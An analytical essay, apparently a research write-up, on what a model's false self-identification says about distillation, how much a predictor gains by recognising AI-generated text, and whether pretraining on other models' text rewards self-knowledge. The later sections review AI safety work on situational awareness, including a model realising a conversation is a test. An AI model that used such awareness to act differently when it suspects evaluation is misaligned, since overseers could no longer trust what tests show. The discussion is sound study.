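A model calling itself ChatGPT is probably weaker evidence of distillation than a model calling itself Claude, because many unrelated models also call themselves ChatGPT. Nobody has measured the rates, but hypothetical numbers can illustrate the difference. Suppose someone starts with a 25 percent suspicion that a company distilled a rival's model, which is odds of 1 to 3. If 60 percent of models distilled from ChatGPT call themselves ChatGPT, and 30 percent of other models do too, the name doubles the odds and raises the suspicion to 40 percent. If the corresponding figures for Claude are 30 and 3 percent, the name multiplies the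 odds by 10 and raises the suspicion to 77 percent. Asking the same model a thousand times would show that it gives the name consistently, but not how it learned to.

"Distilled" can also mean several things: that a model was trained on another model's answers, that its developer took those answers against the provider's terms, or that much of its ability comes from them. If a model consistently calls itself Claude, its training data almost certainly contains text that links an assistant to that name, and probably some of Claude's own answers. The developer may not have known this, since the answers could have come from the open web, or from a public dataset or a data supplier that used Claude. To show that a company took them from Anthropic's service against its terms, an accuser needs access records like the ones Anthropic says it has. Measuring how much of the model's ability comes from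 those answers would take training experiments.

DeepSeek's V3 was already calling itself ChatGPT in December 2024. OpenAI's 2026 memo, as Bloomberg describes it, concerns the training of R1's successor, so even if everything in it is true, it doesn't explain why V3 gave the wrong name. Answers from OpenAI's models on scraped web pages could have caused that.

The absence of a false name proves even less, because some of what Anthropic describes would not affect the name a model gives. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, so that Claude served as the reward model in reinforcement learning. A model trained this way learns from Claude's scores and never has to predict a sentence that Claude wrote.

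*I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* tries to rule out copying altogether. Its argument is that if a model writes very differently from the one it claims to be, it cannot be a copy, so the false name must be a hallucination (a confident invention). The team gave the models questions from HC3, a dataset that pairs human and ChatGPT answers, and measured the share of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech in each model's replies. It then calculated the Euclidean distance between those shares:

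d(p, q) = √Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ)²

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of one part of speech in the two models' answers. Versions of the same model came out close together, with a distance of 0.9 between two sizes of GPT-2. The models with false identities differed clearly from the ones they claimed to be, and the team concluded that hallucination was the cause.

This is reasonable evidence against a relabelled ChatGPT, which is what people suspected iFlytek's Spark was. It is much weaker evidence against distillation. The paper's controls are versions of one model, not a student and its teacher, so we don't know what distance to expect after distillation. A student trained only partly on ChatGPT's answers could well end up with its own mix of nouns and verbs. And if the model learned the name from a few hundred stray answers, those answers would hardly affect how it responds to questions about medicine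 or finance.

The measure is also unstable. Some models from different companies, such as DeepSeek and Yi-34B, looked alike on one set of questions and clearly different on another. The paper is inconsistent about whether six or seven models had false identities, and it could not test one of them, Hailuo AI, which had no suitable API. It also assumes that developers act in good faith, which is partly what the distillation dispute is about.

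Calling the wrong name a "hallucination" explains little, because the term means only that the model gave a false answer. A model that wrongly calls itself ChatGPT has learned that name from its training data. The paper points to inadequate fine-tuning, and reports that none of its four models fine-tuned from Llama 2 had a false identity. This is weak evidence, because four models drawn at random from its 27 would include none of the seven affected ones about 28 percent of the time.

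Claude is the best counterexample to the idea that a model which gives another model's name must have been distilled from it. Claude models have called themselves Qwen, DeepSeek and ChatGPT in Chinese, and one called itself DeepSeek-V3 in Russian. By that reasoning, Anthropic would have distilled Claude from at least three rivals' models. This can't be ruled out, since Anthropic doesn't publish its training data and both Qwen and DeepSeek are free to download. But a distilled model should mostly give one teacher's name, and Claude's false names vary.

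Scraped text and limited identity training explain the pattern more simply. Claude Opus 4.8 misnamed itself only in Chinese, and it did so even through Anthropic's own API, so the cause is not a hosting company substituting another model. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and Chinese web pages probably contain few conversations where the assistant introduces itself as Claude and many where it introduces itself as Qwen or DeepSeek. Anthropic may also have written fewer identity examples in Chinese than in English.

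If this account of Claude is right, V3's "ChatGPT" may have the same kind of cause. The account fits Kimi less well, because Kimi calls itself Claude even in English, where stray web text would more likely have led it to call itself ChatGPT. Kimi's false name is therefore fairly good evidence that Moonshot trained it on Claude's answers, but not evidence of how Moonshot got them.

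## What does a predictor gain by recognising AI-generated text?

A model's name is a tiny part of what a network can learn from other models' text. During pretraining, the network predicts every word of that text, and it can usually predict better once the earlier words suggest that a language model wrote them. Almost all of this gain comes from inferring the source from the text itself. Labelling each document "AI" or "human" at the top would reduce a perfect predictor's loss by less than a thousandth of a bit per token.

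### What a label is worth

Suppose every document X in a corpus has one source S, either a person or a language model, and models wrote 24 percent of the documents. Visokay and colleagues estimated this figure for web pages, but here it is only a convenient assumption.

The entropy H(X) is the lowest average surprise, in bits per document, that any predictor can reach without knowing the source in advance. H(X|S) is the lowest it can reach if it does know. To compare the two, count the bits needed to describe a document together with its source. Describing the source first and then the document must take as many bits as doing it the other way round:

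H(S) + H(X|S) = H(X) + H(S|X)

Rearranging gives

H(X) = H(X|S) + I(S;X), with I(S;X) = H(S) − H(S|X)

I(S;X) is the mutual information between source and document, and it is exactly what the label saves. H(S|X) is the doubt about the source that remains after reading the whole document. It can't be negative, so the label can't save more than H(S), the doubt before reading:

H(S) = −0.24 · log₂ 0.24 − 0.76 · log₂ 0.76 ≈ 0.80 bits

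That comes to 0.0008 bits per token over a document of 1,000 tokens. If the loss is 3 bits per token, the label lowers it by less than 0.03 percent.

Changing the assumed share makes little difference. H(S) is 0.47 bits at a share of 10 percent and reaches its maximum of 1 bit at 50 percent. A more detailed label doesn't help much either. If the AI-generated documents came equally from eight model families, naming the family as well would raise the limit to about 1.5 bits per document.

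### A predictor that never updates

The limit of 0.80 bits per document holds for a perfect predictor, which works out the source as it reads. Now take a predictor that has learned exactly how people write and exactly how models write, but always blends the two in the same proportion:

Q(xₜ) = 0.24 · P_model(xₜ) + 0.76 · P_human(xₜ)

Both probabilities on the right depend on the earlier tokens, but the weights never change. On AI-generated text, Q gives the actual token at least 0.24 times the probability that P_model gives it, so the extra surprise is at most log₂(1/0.24), or 2.06 bits. On human text, it is at most log₂(1/0.76), or 0.40 bits. The average of these limits, weighted by the two shares, is again 0.80 bits. But this time the limit applies to every token, so the loss over 1,000 tokens could be as high as 795 bits. The loss on real text is far smaller, because the predictor would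 reach the limit only if people and models never chose the same token in the same place.

### Updating while reading

A better predictor uses the same blend but revises the weights after each token. As in the calculation about false names, it multiplies the odds, here the odds that a model wrote the text, by P_model(token) / P_human(token).

Suppose a word has a probability of 0.20 at some point if a model is writing and 0.01 if a person is. With a 24 percent prior that the writer is a model, the odds start at 0.24/0.76, or 0.32. If the word appears, the odds rise 20-fold to 6.3, a probability of about 86 percent. Any other word is much weaker evidence, this time for a human writer. It multiplies the starting odds by 0.80/0.99, which lowers the probability of a model to about 20 percent.

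The updated weights improve the prediction at the next such point in the text. With the original weights, the blend gives the word a probability of 0.056, a surprise of 4.2 bits. With the updated weights, it gives 0.174, or 2.5 bits. After both occurrences, the updating predictor has lost 2.05 bits compared with one given the source from the start. Its total loss on an AI-generated document can never exceed 2.06 bits, so it can lose almost nothing more. The fixed blend loses 1.85 bits each time the word appears.

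The table extends the example to a 1,000-token document with 50 such points, assuming people and models write identically everywhere else. It shows the average extra loss, in bits per document, compared with a predictor that has the label.

| Predictor | AI-generated document | Human document | Average over the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infers the source while reading | At most 2.1 | At most 0.4 | At most 0.8 |
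| Fixed 24:76 blend | 8.9 | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| Treats every document as human | 30.9 | 0 | 7.4 |

The 30.9 bits in the last row are 50 times the KL divergence at each point. KL divergence is the extra loss from predicting text that comes from P with the probabilities of Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log₂(P(x)/Q(x))

In this example, a predictor that infers the source of an AI-generated document has a loss about 29 bits lower than one that treats the document as human writing. That is about 1 percent of a total loss of 3,000 bits.

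A predictor may gain much more when sources really differ. A predictor can also compress text, because the number of bits needed to store a text equals the predictor's total surprisal on it. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) reports that fitting small add-on weights to text a language model had written in a given domain made lossless compression of such text twice as good as with the unadapted model. The add-ons learned the subject matter as well as the writing model's habits, so only part of that gain comes from recognising the source.

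A predictor can infer the source from a short stretch of text if human and AI-generated text differ. Radvand and Duenyas (2025), in *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*, prove that the errors in deciding whether a known model wrote a text fall exponentially with the text's length. Uncertainty about the source therefore worsens predictions mostly near the start of a document.

The gain from recognising AI-generated text rises and then falls as that text's share of the corpus grows. For any given pair of sources, I(S;X) is zero when people wrote the whole corpus and when models wrote all of it, because the source is then already known. The reward for predicting AI-generated text well, once the predictor has recognised it, keeps growing as the share grows.

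### Labels in real training

Experiments with labelled training data broadly agree with the theory. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) trained small networks on artificial sentences from 32 grammars. In some runs, half the sentences came with a label that identified the grammar fully or in part. On test sentences without a label, the networks predicted the next token equally well whether or not they had trained with labels. At the fiftieth token, for instance, the loss was 0.7483 without labels in training and 0.7479 with full labels.

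When the test sentences did have labels, the loss was substantially lower, which fits the entropy bound. A full label identifies one of 32 equally likely grammars, so it carries 5 bits. The grammars produce sentences of 32 to 243 symbols, so the label can save a perfect predictor between 0.02 and 0.16 bits per symbol. That is at least 25 times what an AI label can save per token on a 1,000-token document.

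Higuchi's team also tested whether the networks had learned to infer the grammar, by training simple classifiers to identify it from the networks' internal states. After five tokens, the classifiers performed much better on networks trained without labels than on those trained with detailed labels, where results were around chance. The gap largely disappeared after 50 to 100 tokens. Ordinary pretraining has no source labels, so it should encourage a network to infer sources early.

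In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of real web text from FineWeb-Edu, with a label before 90 percent of the documents. Neither a quality score nor a topic-and-format label noticeably changed the speed of training, even though the topic-and-format label had 576 possible values and could carry up to 9.2 bits. They did not test a yes-or-no label for AI-generated text, but it would carry at most 1 bit, so a large benefit would be surprising.

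The full web address did help. In tests that gave five worked examples with each question, the model trained with it needed 60 billion tokens to match the standard model's results at 100 billion. An address carries far more information than a choice between two sources, and often contains words from the headline. But *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) concludes, from tests that included scrambled addresses, that such labels work mainly by grouping documents from the same source. Real networks are imperfect predictors, so a label may help them learn in ways the entropy bound doesn't cover.

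### What differs between human and AI-generated text

Word choice is the most obvious difference between AI-generated and human text. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) counted "one of the most" 2,787 times in a large collection of AI-generated text and 870 times in a large collection of human text. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) summarises an earlier study in which GPT-4o and its smaller version used words such as "camaraderie" and "palpable" more than 100 times as often as people did. If this were true of all AI-generated text, seeing "palpable" once would raise the probability that a text is AI-generated from 24 percent to 97 percent.

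Grammar also differs. In the same earlier study, assistants used present participial clauses (such as "highlighting the need for reform" at the end of a sentence) two to five times as often as people. In *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human*, Dentella, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that ChatGPT tends to use nouns rather than verbs and varies its style less between kinds of text than people do.

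This lower variability makes AI-generated text easier to predict. *The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (2026) found that it compresses better than human text, and that the difference grows with length. AI-generated text may also be becoming less varied. According to *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026), assistants from 2025 use a narrower range of words and sentence structures than older models, while human news writing has stayed about the same. A predictor that recognises AI-generated text should therefore concentrate its probability on fewer continuations.

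Sampling settings can have a similar effect. A chatbot's software picks each token at random from the model's probabilities, usually after adjusting them with a temperature T:

P_T(x) ∝ P(x)^(1/T)

At a sampling temperature of 0.5, token probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 become about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. A predictor that allowed for this would have a loss of 0.6 bits instead of 1 when the most likely token appears. Some software also discards the least likely tokens, so a very odd word choice is evidence of a human author.

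These settings are hard to infer from the text alone, though. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell apart answers the same model produced under different settings. Accuracy was at most 59.6 percent when choosing between two sampling methods, where guessing gives 50 percent, and 37.9 percent when choosing among five temperatures, where guessing gives 20 percent.

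Other differences are rarer but give stronger evidence. A refusal that begins "As an AI language model" is almost conclusive, unless the page is quoting a chatbot. Typical errors can also help. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, asked current models to explain their guesses about who wrote a text. In their explanations, the models associated Google's Gemini with clichés and invented quotes. A predictor that recognises such text should rely less on its memory of what the quoted person really said when predicting quotes.

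Dates are also informative. A text from before 2020 is almost certainly human, and a model without web search can't describe events from after its knowledge cut-off, the date where its training data ends. But a date mentioned in a text is a risky clue, because a chatbot can write about 2015 as easily as a person can. Desai and colleagues looked at texts in which a model had written up a person's ideas. Claude Opus 5.5 normally judged correctly who wrote the wording in 80.3 percent of them, but in only 35.4 percent when it argued from a date that the text was older than language models. It seldom depended on dates, however. When the team changed every year in 190 documents to 2026, at most four of its verdicts on the wording changed.

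### Telling model families apart

ChatGPT and Claude write differently, so a predictor that can tell them apart can adjust its expectations further than one that only recognises text as AI-generated. Sun and colleagues gave the same prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek, and trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each. The classifier identified the right model for 97.1 percent of new answers.

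Much of the evidence was in the word choice. When the team removed punctuation and formatting and shuffled the words, the classifier was still 88.9 percent accurate. ChatGPT favoured "certainly" and "such as", while Claude favoured "according to" and "based on". The classifier was about 50 percent accurate with only the first token, and excerpts longer than 256 tokens added little accuracy. Telling apart models from the same family was harder, and the classifier was right 59.8 percent of the time among four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

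*Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr et al., 2026) applied a much simpler classifier to text from newer models in eight families and tested how well the differences survived changes to the text.

| Test | Candidates | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, original answers | 5 chatbots | 97.1% | 20% |
| Sun and colleagues, words shuffled | 5 chatbots | 88.9% | 20% |
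| Sun and colleagues, summaries of the answers | 5 chatbots | 58.1% | 20% |
| Modarres and colleagues, original answers | 8 families | 81.4% | 12.5% |
| Modarres and colleagues, paraphrased, with formatting and punctuation removed | 8 families | 55.9% | 12.5% |
| Modarres and colleagues, first 50 words of the paraphrased text | 8 families | About 22% | 12.5% |
| Modarres and colleagues, task was to rewrite a given text | 8 families | 35.9% | 12.5% |

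The last row matters for pretraining because much synthetic data consists of reworded web pages. A network is probably worse at identifying which model reworded a page than which model wrote a chatbot answer, though it may still detect that a model was involved. Armstrong (2026), *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, reports a test on financial texts in which accuracy at identifying the model fell from 98.7 percent to 29.0 percent after style rewriting, while generated text could still be distinguished from human text almost perfectly.

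The classifiers in Sun's and Modarres's tests had training examples from every candidate and chose from a fixed list. Desai and colleagues instead gave current models a single text, with no examples or list of candidates, and asked them to name the developer. Opus 5.5 was right for 98 percent of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. On texts from eight other developers' models, no model was right more than 35 percent of the time. Most texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 were mistaken for Claude's, which fits with earlier Kimi models calling themselves Claude.

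Training on another model's text passes on its style. Sun's team fine-tuned two copies of the same Qwen base model, one on answers from Llama and the other on answers from Google's Gemma. A classifier could then tell the copies apart with 98.9 percent accuracy. When they instead fine-tuned Llama and Gemma base models on the same ChatGPT dialogues, accuracy at telling those two apart dropped from 96.5 to 59.8 percent. A predictor can therefore learn to recognise a style, which several models may share. But related training doesn't always make models indistinguishable. Modarres and colleagues could tell distilled students from their teachers with 75 to nearly 100 percent accuracy, and the survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) cites evidence of recognisable differences even between models trained on identical data.

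### One more kind of author

Most of these tests used separate classifiers or finished assistants, so they don't show what a base model learns in pretraining. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) comes closer to showing this. It tested six open base models and their post-trained versions on German texts by people and by AI, including student chat messages that had never been published. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal states separated the two kinds of text well. The models' own answers about who wrote a text did not separate them well, and often ranked the human texts as more AI-like than the AI-generated ones.

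A model can therefore hold information about a text's source that its answers don't reflect. This information can still reduce prediction loss if it affects the next-token probabilities. Laubrock's classifiers show that the information was present, but not that the models used it for prediction. *SV-Detect* (2026) similarly builds an AI text detector that reads the internal states of a language model with fixed weights.

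Laubrock's results also show that having written a text does little to help a model recognise it as AI-generated. In a pilot study, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 judged short chat messages, some of which they had written themselves in the style of a student. GPT-5.4 called at most 7 percent of its own messages AI-generated, and Opus 4.6 at most 14 percent. Classifiers that used only words and short phrases separated the human and AI-generated texts well. Models did much better in Desai's study, which used newer models and longer texts, averaging 751 words. Even there, the team found only a minimal effect of models recognising their own writing, though this rests on a small comparison of two models' scores for stories.

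The classifiers in Sun's study are further evidence of this. The team fine-tuned networks including ELMo and BERT to recognise the five chatbots. Both date from 2018, years before any of those chatbots existed, and both were right about 91 percent of the time. A plain table of weights for words and word pairs, which contains no information about itself, reached 85.5 percent.

The mixture formula doesn't require any either. It combines P_model and P_human using a weight that changes with the evidence, and it would work just as well for a corpus of sermons and recipes. A network that resembles the source may have an easier way to compute P_model, but that is a separate question.

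Current models recognise individual people in much the same way. Desai and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 55 percent of 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference, and the username behind 69 percent of comments by very active Reddit users. Success depended on how familiar the model was with an author. Opus 5.5 identified the writer of 92 percent of stories by people it reported as very familiar, and of under 2 percent of texts by people it reported as unfamiliar. Fable 5.2 can learn how a Reddit user writes without being one. A network can likewise learn ChatGPT's typical words, openings and refusals as the habits of another kind of author, and so predict ChatGPT's text better without any information about itself.

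## Does predicting other models' text reward a model for knowing itself?

Predicting other models' text probably rewards a model only a little for knowing itself. A network that resembles the model that wrote a text predicts that text well just by running as usual, so the resemblance lowers its loss whether or not it has a self-model. A self-model could lower the loss further if the two networks share a trait that the predictor's ordinary output doesn't show, but few predictions probably depend on such traits.

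### The argument for a reward

Some writers on AI safety think that AI-generated text in the training data pushes a network towards self-awareness. They don't necessarily mean consciousness. Their claim is that the network predicts such text better if it has a self-model and uses it. The reasoning has five steps:

1. Pretraining corpora contain text that language models wrote, and filters don't remove all of it.
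2. The network in training resembles those models. It has a similar design, learns from much of the same text, and tends to represent things in similar ways.
3. To predict a human author, the network has to work out what a very different kind of mind would write. For an AI author, there is a cheaper route, which is to answer the question "What would I write next?"
4. Training favours cheaper routes to a low loss, so it favours recognising AI-generated text and then using information about oneself.
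5. This pressure grows with the share of AI-generated text in the corpus.

DeepSeek has said that its own web data contains AI-generated text, so it is safe to claim that such text gets into training corpora, but the other claims are open to dispute.

The dispute predates this form of the argument and has usually been about a broader skill called situational awareness. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes this skill as identifying which general knowledge applies to the model itself and its circumstances, and using that knowledge when choosing actions. It includes self-knowledge as well as abilities such as realising that a conversation is a test. *Taken out of context* (2023) discusses how pretraining might produce situational awareness in an appendix that it calls speculative and possibly mistaken.

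*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) compares a language model to a system that predicts what a camera will show. The "camera" is the whole process that turns events in the world into training text, including scraping and filtering. A good predictor has to model some of this process, which includes AI authors, and the paper regards those authors as a source of danger. But it considers situational awareness only minimally relevant to the pretraining objective, and notes that reinforcement learning could change this.

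One reader objected that self-knowledge could lower the loss in several ways. A network might use knowledge of how developers select their data. It might use knowledge of how neural networks work to predict machine learning papers, and knowledge of how AI companies' models behave to predict what those companies will do. It might also use its own structure to predict other AI systems, or predict its own outputs if any appeared in the training data.

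Most of these benefits don't need a self-model. A network can learn how developers filter web pages by reading articles about filtering, just as it learns chemistry from articles about chemistry. It would need information about itself only to consult its own structure or predict its own outputs.

The same reader expected the benefit to grow as developers clean their data more thoroughly. Deduplication may be an example. If a corpus holds only one copy of each document, a passage that begins like a document the network has already seen is unlikely to be a second copy, so the network should rely less on its memory of the earlier document. But training can produce this behavior even if the network has no knowledge of deduplication, because reciting remembered documents would seldom lower the loss on such a corpus.

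One of the paper's authors clarified in reply that situational awareness does matter in pretraining, but less than in settings where the model acts directly in the world, such as reinforcement learning. So both sides accept that there is some benefit but disagree about its size.

### Similar networks predict each other anyway

Suppose two networks have the same design and learned from nearly the same text, and one has to predict a web page that the other wrote. At one point, the author gave three possible words probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and the predictor gives them 0.45, 0.33 and 0.22. The predictor's average surprise here can't fall below 1.49 bits, because the author's software picked the word at random. It is only 0.007 bits above that minimum, even though the predictor treats the page like any other text and has no information that the author is a network or that it is one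 itself. A perfect self-model could therefore lower its average surprise at this point by at most 0.007 bits.

The argument has a serious problem. It requires the author and the predictor to be alike, but the more alike they are, the less a self-model can add, and if the two networks were identical it would add nothing.

Asking "What would I write next?" would also do little to help a base model predict text. A person can distinguish what they would say from what they expect someone else to say, but a base model writes by sampling from its predictions. When given a sermon to continue, for example, it writes like a preacher. Its answer to the question would therefore be the prediction it already has to compute.

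Research on finished models fits this view. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one team's finding that models predict each other better when they are more similar. A model's advantage at predicting itself was no larger than expected from this similarity.

### Reusing a computation

A better version of the argument starts from the fact that people wrote most of the corpus. A network's usual predictions are therefore tuned to human authors, and it may have to do something different to predict an AI author.

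If a historian wrote a web page that gives the year of an obscure treaty, the year is probably right, because historians look things up. If a chatbot wrote the page without web search, the year came from what its network learned in training and may well be wrong. A similar network trained on similar text is likely to favour the same wrong year, so its own best guess predicts the chatbot's answer better than it predicts the historian's. It may also assign high probability to the same invented quotations and book titles.

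To benefit from this, the network has to recognise AI-generated text and then give its own guess more weight. Doing so reuses its own computation, and training can produce this behaviour as a simple rule. When the text looks like a chatbot's, the network gives more weight to the year it remembers and less to the possibility that the author checked the year. The rule works because the two networks are similar, but the network doesn't have to represent that similarity.

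A network with an explicit self-model would instead hold information about itself, for example that it sees words as tokens and not as letters. It would also represent the author as the same kind of system and infer that the author probably miscounts letters too. This could help in situations the training text never covered, where a learned rule has no basis for a prediction.

The loss alone can't show which of these a network has learned, because both lower it. Researchers might find out by altering only the network's information about itself, which should change its predictions of chatbot answers about dates only if it used a self-model to make them. Damaging the part of the network that recalls dates wouldn't settle the question, because those predictions should get worse in either case. The network's information about itself would be hard to find, if it exists.

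Training does not directly reward a network for using less computation. A standard network runs the same layers for every token, so an easy prediction takes as much computation as a hard one, and the loss formula has no term for computation. Training does indirectly favour reusing computations, because a network has a limited number of weights and reuse leaves more of them for other things. It is less clear that this favours a self-model, which takes up weights of its own. A network also cannot run a complete copy of itself and then work on the result within a single prediction, because the copy would use up all of its layers.

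### An upper limit on the gain

Let P be the author's probabilities and Q the predictor's. Over text that the author wrote, the predictor's average loss is

loss = H(P) + D(P‖Q)

where H(P) is the entropy of the author's choices and D(P‖Q) is the KL divergence. No knowledge of any kind can bring the loss below H(P). If a share a of all training tokens comes from such authors, then the most that self-knowledge can take off the average loss is

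maximum gain = a · D(P‖Q)

Here, Q is the prediction of a network that recognises AI-generated text but has no self-model. Q therefore already includes the gain from recognising the source, so that gain doesn't count towards the limit.

To estimate D, we need to know how much language models differ. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) scored 10,000 text chunks from the Pile with many models. It estimated the divergence between two models from how much the gap between their scores varied from text to text. The results are in bits per byte, and a token of English is roughly four bytes. The last column of the table assumes that 10 percent of the training tokens are AI-generated, close to the middle result of the earlier illustrative calculation for scraped text.

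| Pair of models | KL divergence, bits per byte | Bits per token | Maximum gain, bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same design and size, different random seed | About 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Base model and its fine-tuned version (median) | 0.40 | 1.6 | 0.16 |
| Two random models of the same type (median) | 0.95 | 3.8 | 0.38 |
| Two random models of any type (median) | 2.2 | 8.8 | 0.88 |

The random seed sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training data, so two networks that differ only in seed are about as similar as two separately trained networks can be. If a self-model could save up to 0.4 bits per token on 10 percent of the tokens, it would save at most 0.04 bits per token overall, or 1.3 percent of a loss of 3 bits per token.

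The figures in the lower rows are probably too high for this purpose. Kishino and colleagues put the entropy of their texts at about 0.71 bits per byte, or 2.8 bits per token. An extra loss of 8.8 bits per token would make another model's writing far harder for a typical model to predict than human writing, but the Binoculars detector works because model-written text is usually easier to predict. The estimates also come from a mostly human-written corpus, and the team did not examine how they would change on other kinds of text. The seed figure is based on one small model, Pythia-410M.

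Developers would welcome a 1.3 percent cut in loss, so the limit doesn't refute the argument by itself. But a self-model could achieve only part of that cut. Two seeds differ because of chance events in training, and a self-model can't reveal how chance affected another network, so it would save little of the 0.4 bits. What the two networks have in common mostly shows in the predictor's ordinary output already, so a self-model helps only where they share a trait that this output doesn't show.

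D also shrinks as the network reads more AI-generated text, because it learns how chatbots write from examples, just as it learns how lawyers write. When such text is rare, the limit on the gain is small because a is small, and as it becomes more common, less of D is left for a self-model to save. Even a tiny share of a large corpus can hold more chatbot text than the dialogues that taught OLMo 2 to speak as an assistant. So the pressure towards self-knowledge need not keep growing with the share of AI-generated text, although the argument claims it does.

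Even a small reduction in loss can affect what a network learns. Networks learn facts that appear in only a handful of documents, though each fact lowers the average loss by a tiny amount. But a model could get much of the same reduction by observing how AI authors write, without a self-model.

### Where a self-model might still help

AI authors differ from human authors in their assistant training, sampling settings, tokenisation errors and missing senses. Because of these differences, a self-model could help reduce a model's error in predicting AI-written text.

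Assistant training is probably the largest difference between the model that wrote a chatbot answer and the model predicting it in pretraining, since typically only the first has been through post-training. Kishino and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning changes a model about four times as much as a new random seed does. A base model that examined itself would find no trace of the training that made ChatGPT polite, so it has to learn about that politeness from ChatGPT's text or from articles about ChatGPT.

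Sampling settings are no easier to find by self-examination. The temperature is set in the chatbot's software, outside the network, and pretraining doesn't use one because the network only scores existing text. The network can learn that chatbot text contains fewer unlikely words than its predictions would otherwise suggest, and sharpen those predictions. This adjustment reuses the network's own output but needs no self-model. For finished models, *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes a strict test of self-knowledge, in which a model has to judge the temperature used to generate its own sentence better than a different model does from the same prompt and sentence.

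Tokenisation errors are the strongest case for the argument. Networks receive words as tokens, so they have no direct access to the letters, and older chatbots often miscounted the letters in words such as "strawberry". A predictor with the same limitation may make the same mistake, and if it does, its ordinary output is already a good prediction. But if the corpus also contains many human-written pages with the correct count, the predictor will have learned the right answer. It will then predict a chatbot's text better by allowing for the chatbot getting the count wrong. Knowing that language models lack direct access to letters would help, and the network could in principle learn this from information about itself.

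The model could also learn this from the many articles and jokes about chatbots that can't spell. A self-model would help most with errors that nobody has written about and that are too rare to learn from examples, but these errors contribute very little to the loss. A self-model could also mispredict another model's errors. Model families often split words into tokens differently, so a word that is hard for one to spell may be easier for another.

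The same reasoning applies to missing senses. A person describing a kitchen may mention a cracked blue tile because it is there. A text-only model can't look at a kitchen, so it tends to choose details that are typical of one. A network that took this into account when predicting the model's text would assign a lower probability to unusual details. Here too, the network could use a self-model to make this adjustment, but training on many AI-generated stories would teach it the same thing. This applies less to the many current models that also process images than to their predecessors.

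If a self-model saved a tenth (an invented fraction) of the 0.04 bits per token, it would lower the loss by 0.004 bits per token, or about 0.13 percent.

### Predicting older models

People who make the argument concede that a network never sees its own text during pretraining, because it hasn't written any yet. The AI-generated text in its corpus comes from earlier models, often built by other companies, so at best the network learns about systems that resemble it.

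Self-knowledge can mislead a model when it predicts text from an older one. Suppose the corpus contains multiplications by a 2023 chatbot that got 40 percent of them right, and the new network can do such sums almost perfectly. If the network relies on its own ability, it might give the correct answer a probability of 95 percent. Counting all wrong answers together, its average surprise is then about 1.65 bits higher than if it had given the correct answer a probability of 40 percent. To predict the old chatbot well, the network has to treat it as a different, weaker author. As models improve, their own answers become a worse guide to the old text in their training data.

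Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, fine-tuned models on data about the models' own behaviour in tests. This could improve a model's predictions about the behaviour it had trained on, but it also changed that behaviour, so the fine-tuned model was partly describing what it had been like before.

People who make the argument also say that a network builds its self-model by observing text, just as it builds its models of other authors. On this view, the self-model has no special protection, and a few words in the prompt can distort it. The behaviour of finished assistants fits this view. Gemma calls itself Lyra when the prompt sets up a fantasy character, and OLMo 2 mostly claimed to be conscious when the prompt told it to ignore its guidelines. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* cites work in which models changed their outputs to match AI systems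 described in their training data, even though the descriptions contained no example outputs.

This second point is plausible, but it is much weaker than the original claim. If a network learns about AI authors the same way it learns about Reddit users, then predicting AI-generated text rewards the network for knowing about a certain kind of author, not for having any special access to itself.

That knowledge may still affect what the model later says about itself, because post-training can link the word "I" to what the network learned about chatbots in pretraining. The result would be a self-model of sorts, fairly accurate wherever the new model resembles the old ones. Pretraining would have supplied only the content of this self-model, since the model would not have applied it to itself until post-training.

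### Closer matches

The predictor and the author can be more alike when the author is an earlier model from the same developer, as when DeepSeek trained R1 on some of R1-Zero's outputs. The predictor's self-knowledge would then be a more accurate guide to the author, because the two have more in common. But the predictor's ordinary output would also be closer to the author's, so a self-model would have less to improve.

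The limiting case is a network that trains on its own samples. If P(x) is the probability it gives to a text x, and ∇ stands for the change in a quantity when the weights move slightly, then the average push from next-token training on those samples is

Σ P(x) · ∇log P(x) = Σ ∇P(x) = ∇ Σ P(x) = ∇1 = 0

When a network trains on its own unedited text, sampled at a temperature of 1, its predicted probabilities already match the ones that produced the text. The probabilities of all possible texts always add up to 1, so the updates from different samples cancel out on average. Training on that text therefore doesn't push the network in any particular direction, including towards a better self-model.

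Developers usually train on selected samples, such as correct solutions or answers that people prefer, and the network learns whatever separates these from the rest. In this kind of training, and in reinforcement learning generally, self-knowledge can help a model for reasons unrelated to predicting AI-generated text. A model that tends to get long multiplications wrong will earn more reward if it uses a calculator. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* argues that models trained with human feedback may come to use information about themselves because it would raise their reward on many tasks.

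*a case for llms as self predictors*, an essay from a research training programme called MATS, argues that a system which deals with other agents needs to model them, including their models of the system itself, and that this may lead it to model itself. The idea fits a model that negotiates with people or other models, but it fits pretraining poorly because the text's writers finished long before and do not react to the network's predictions.

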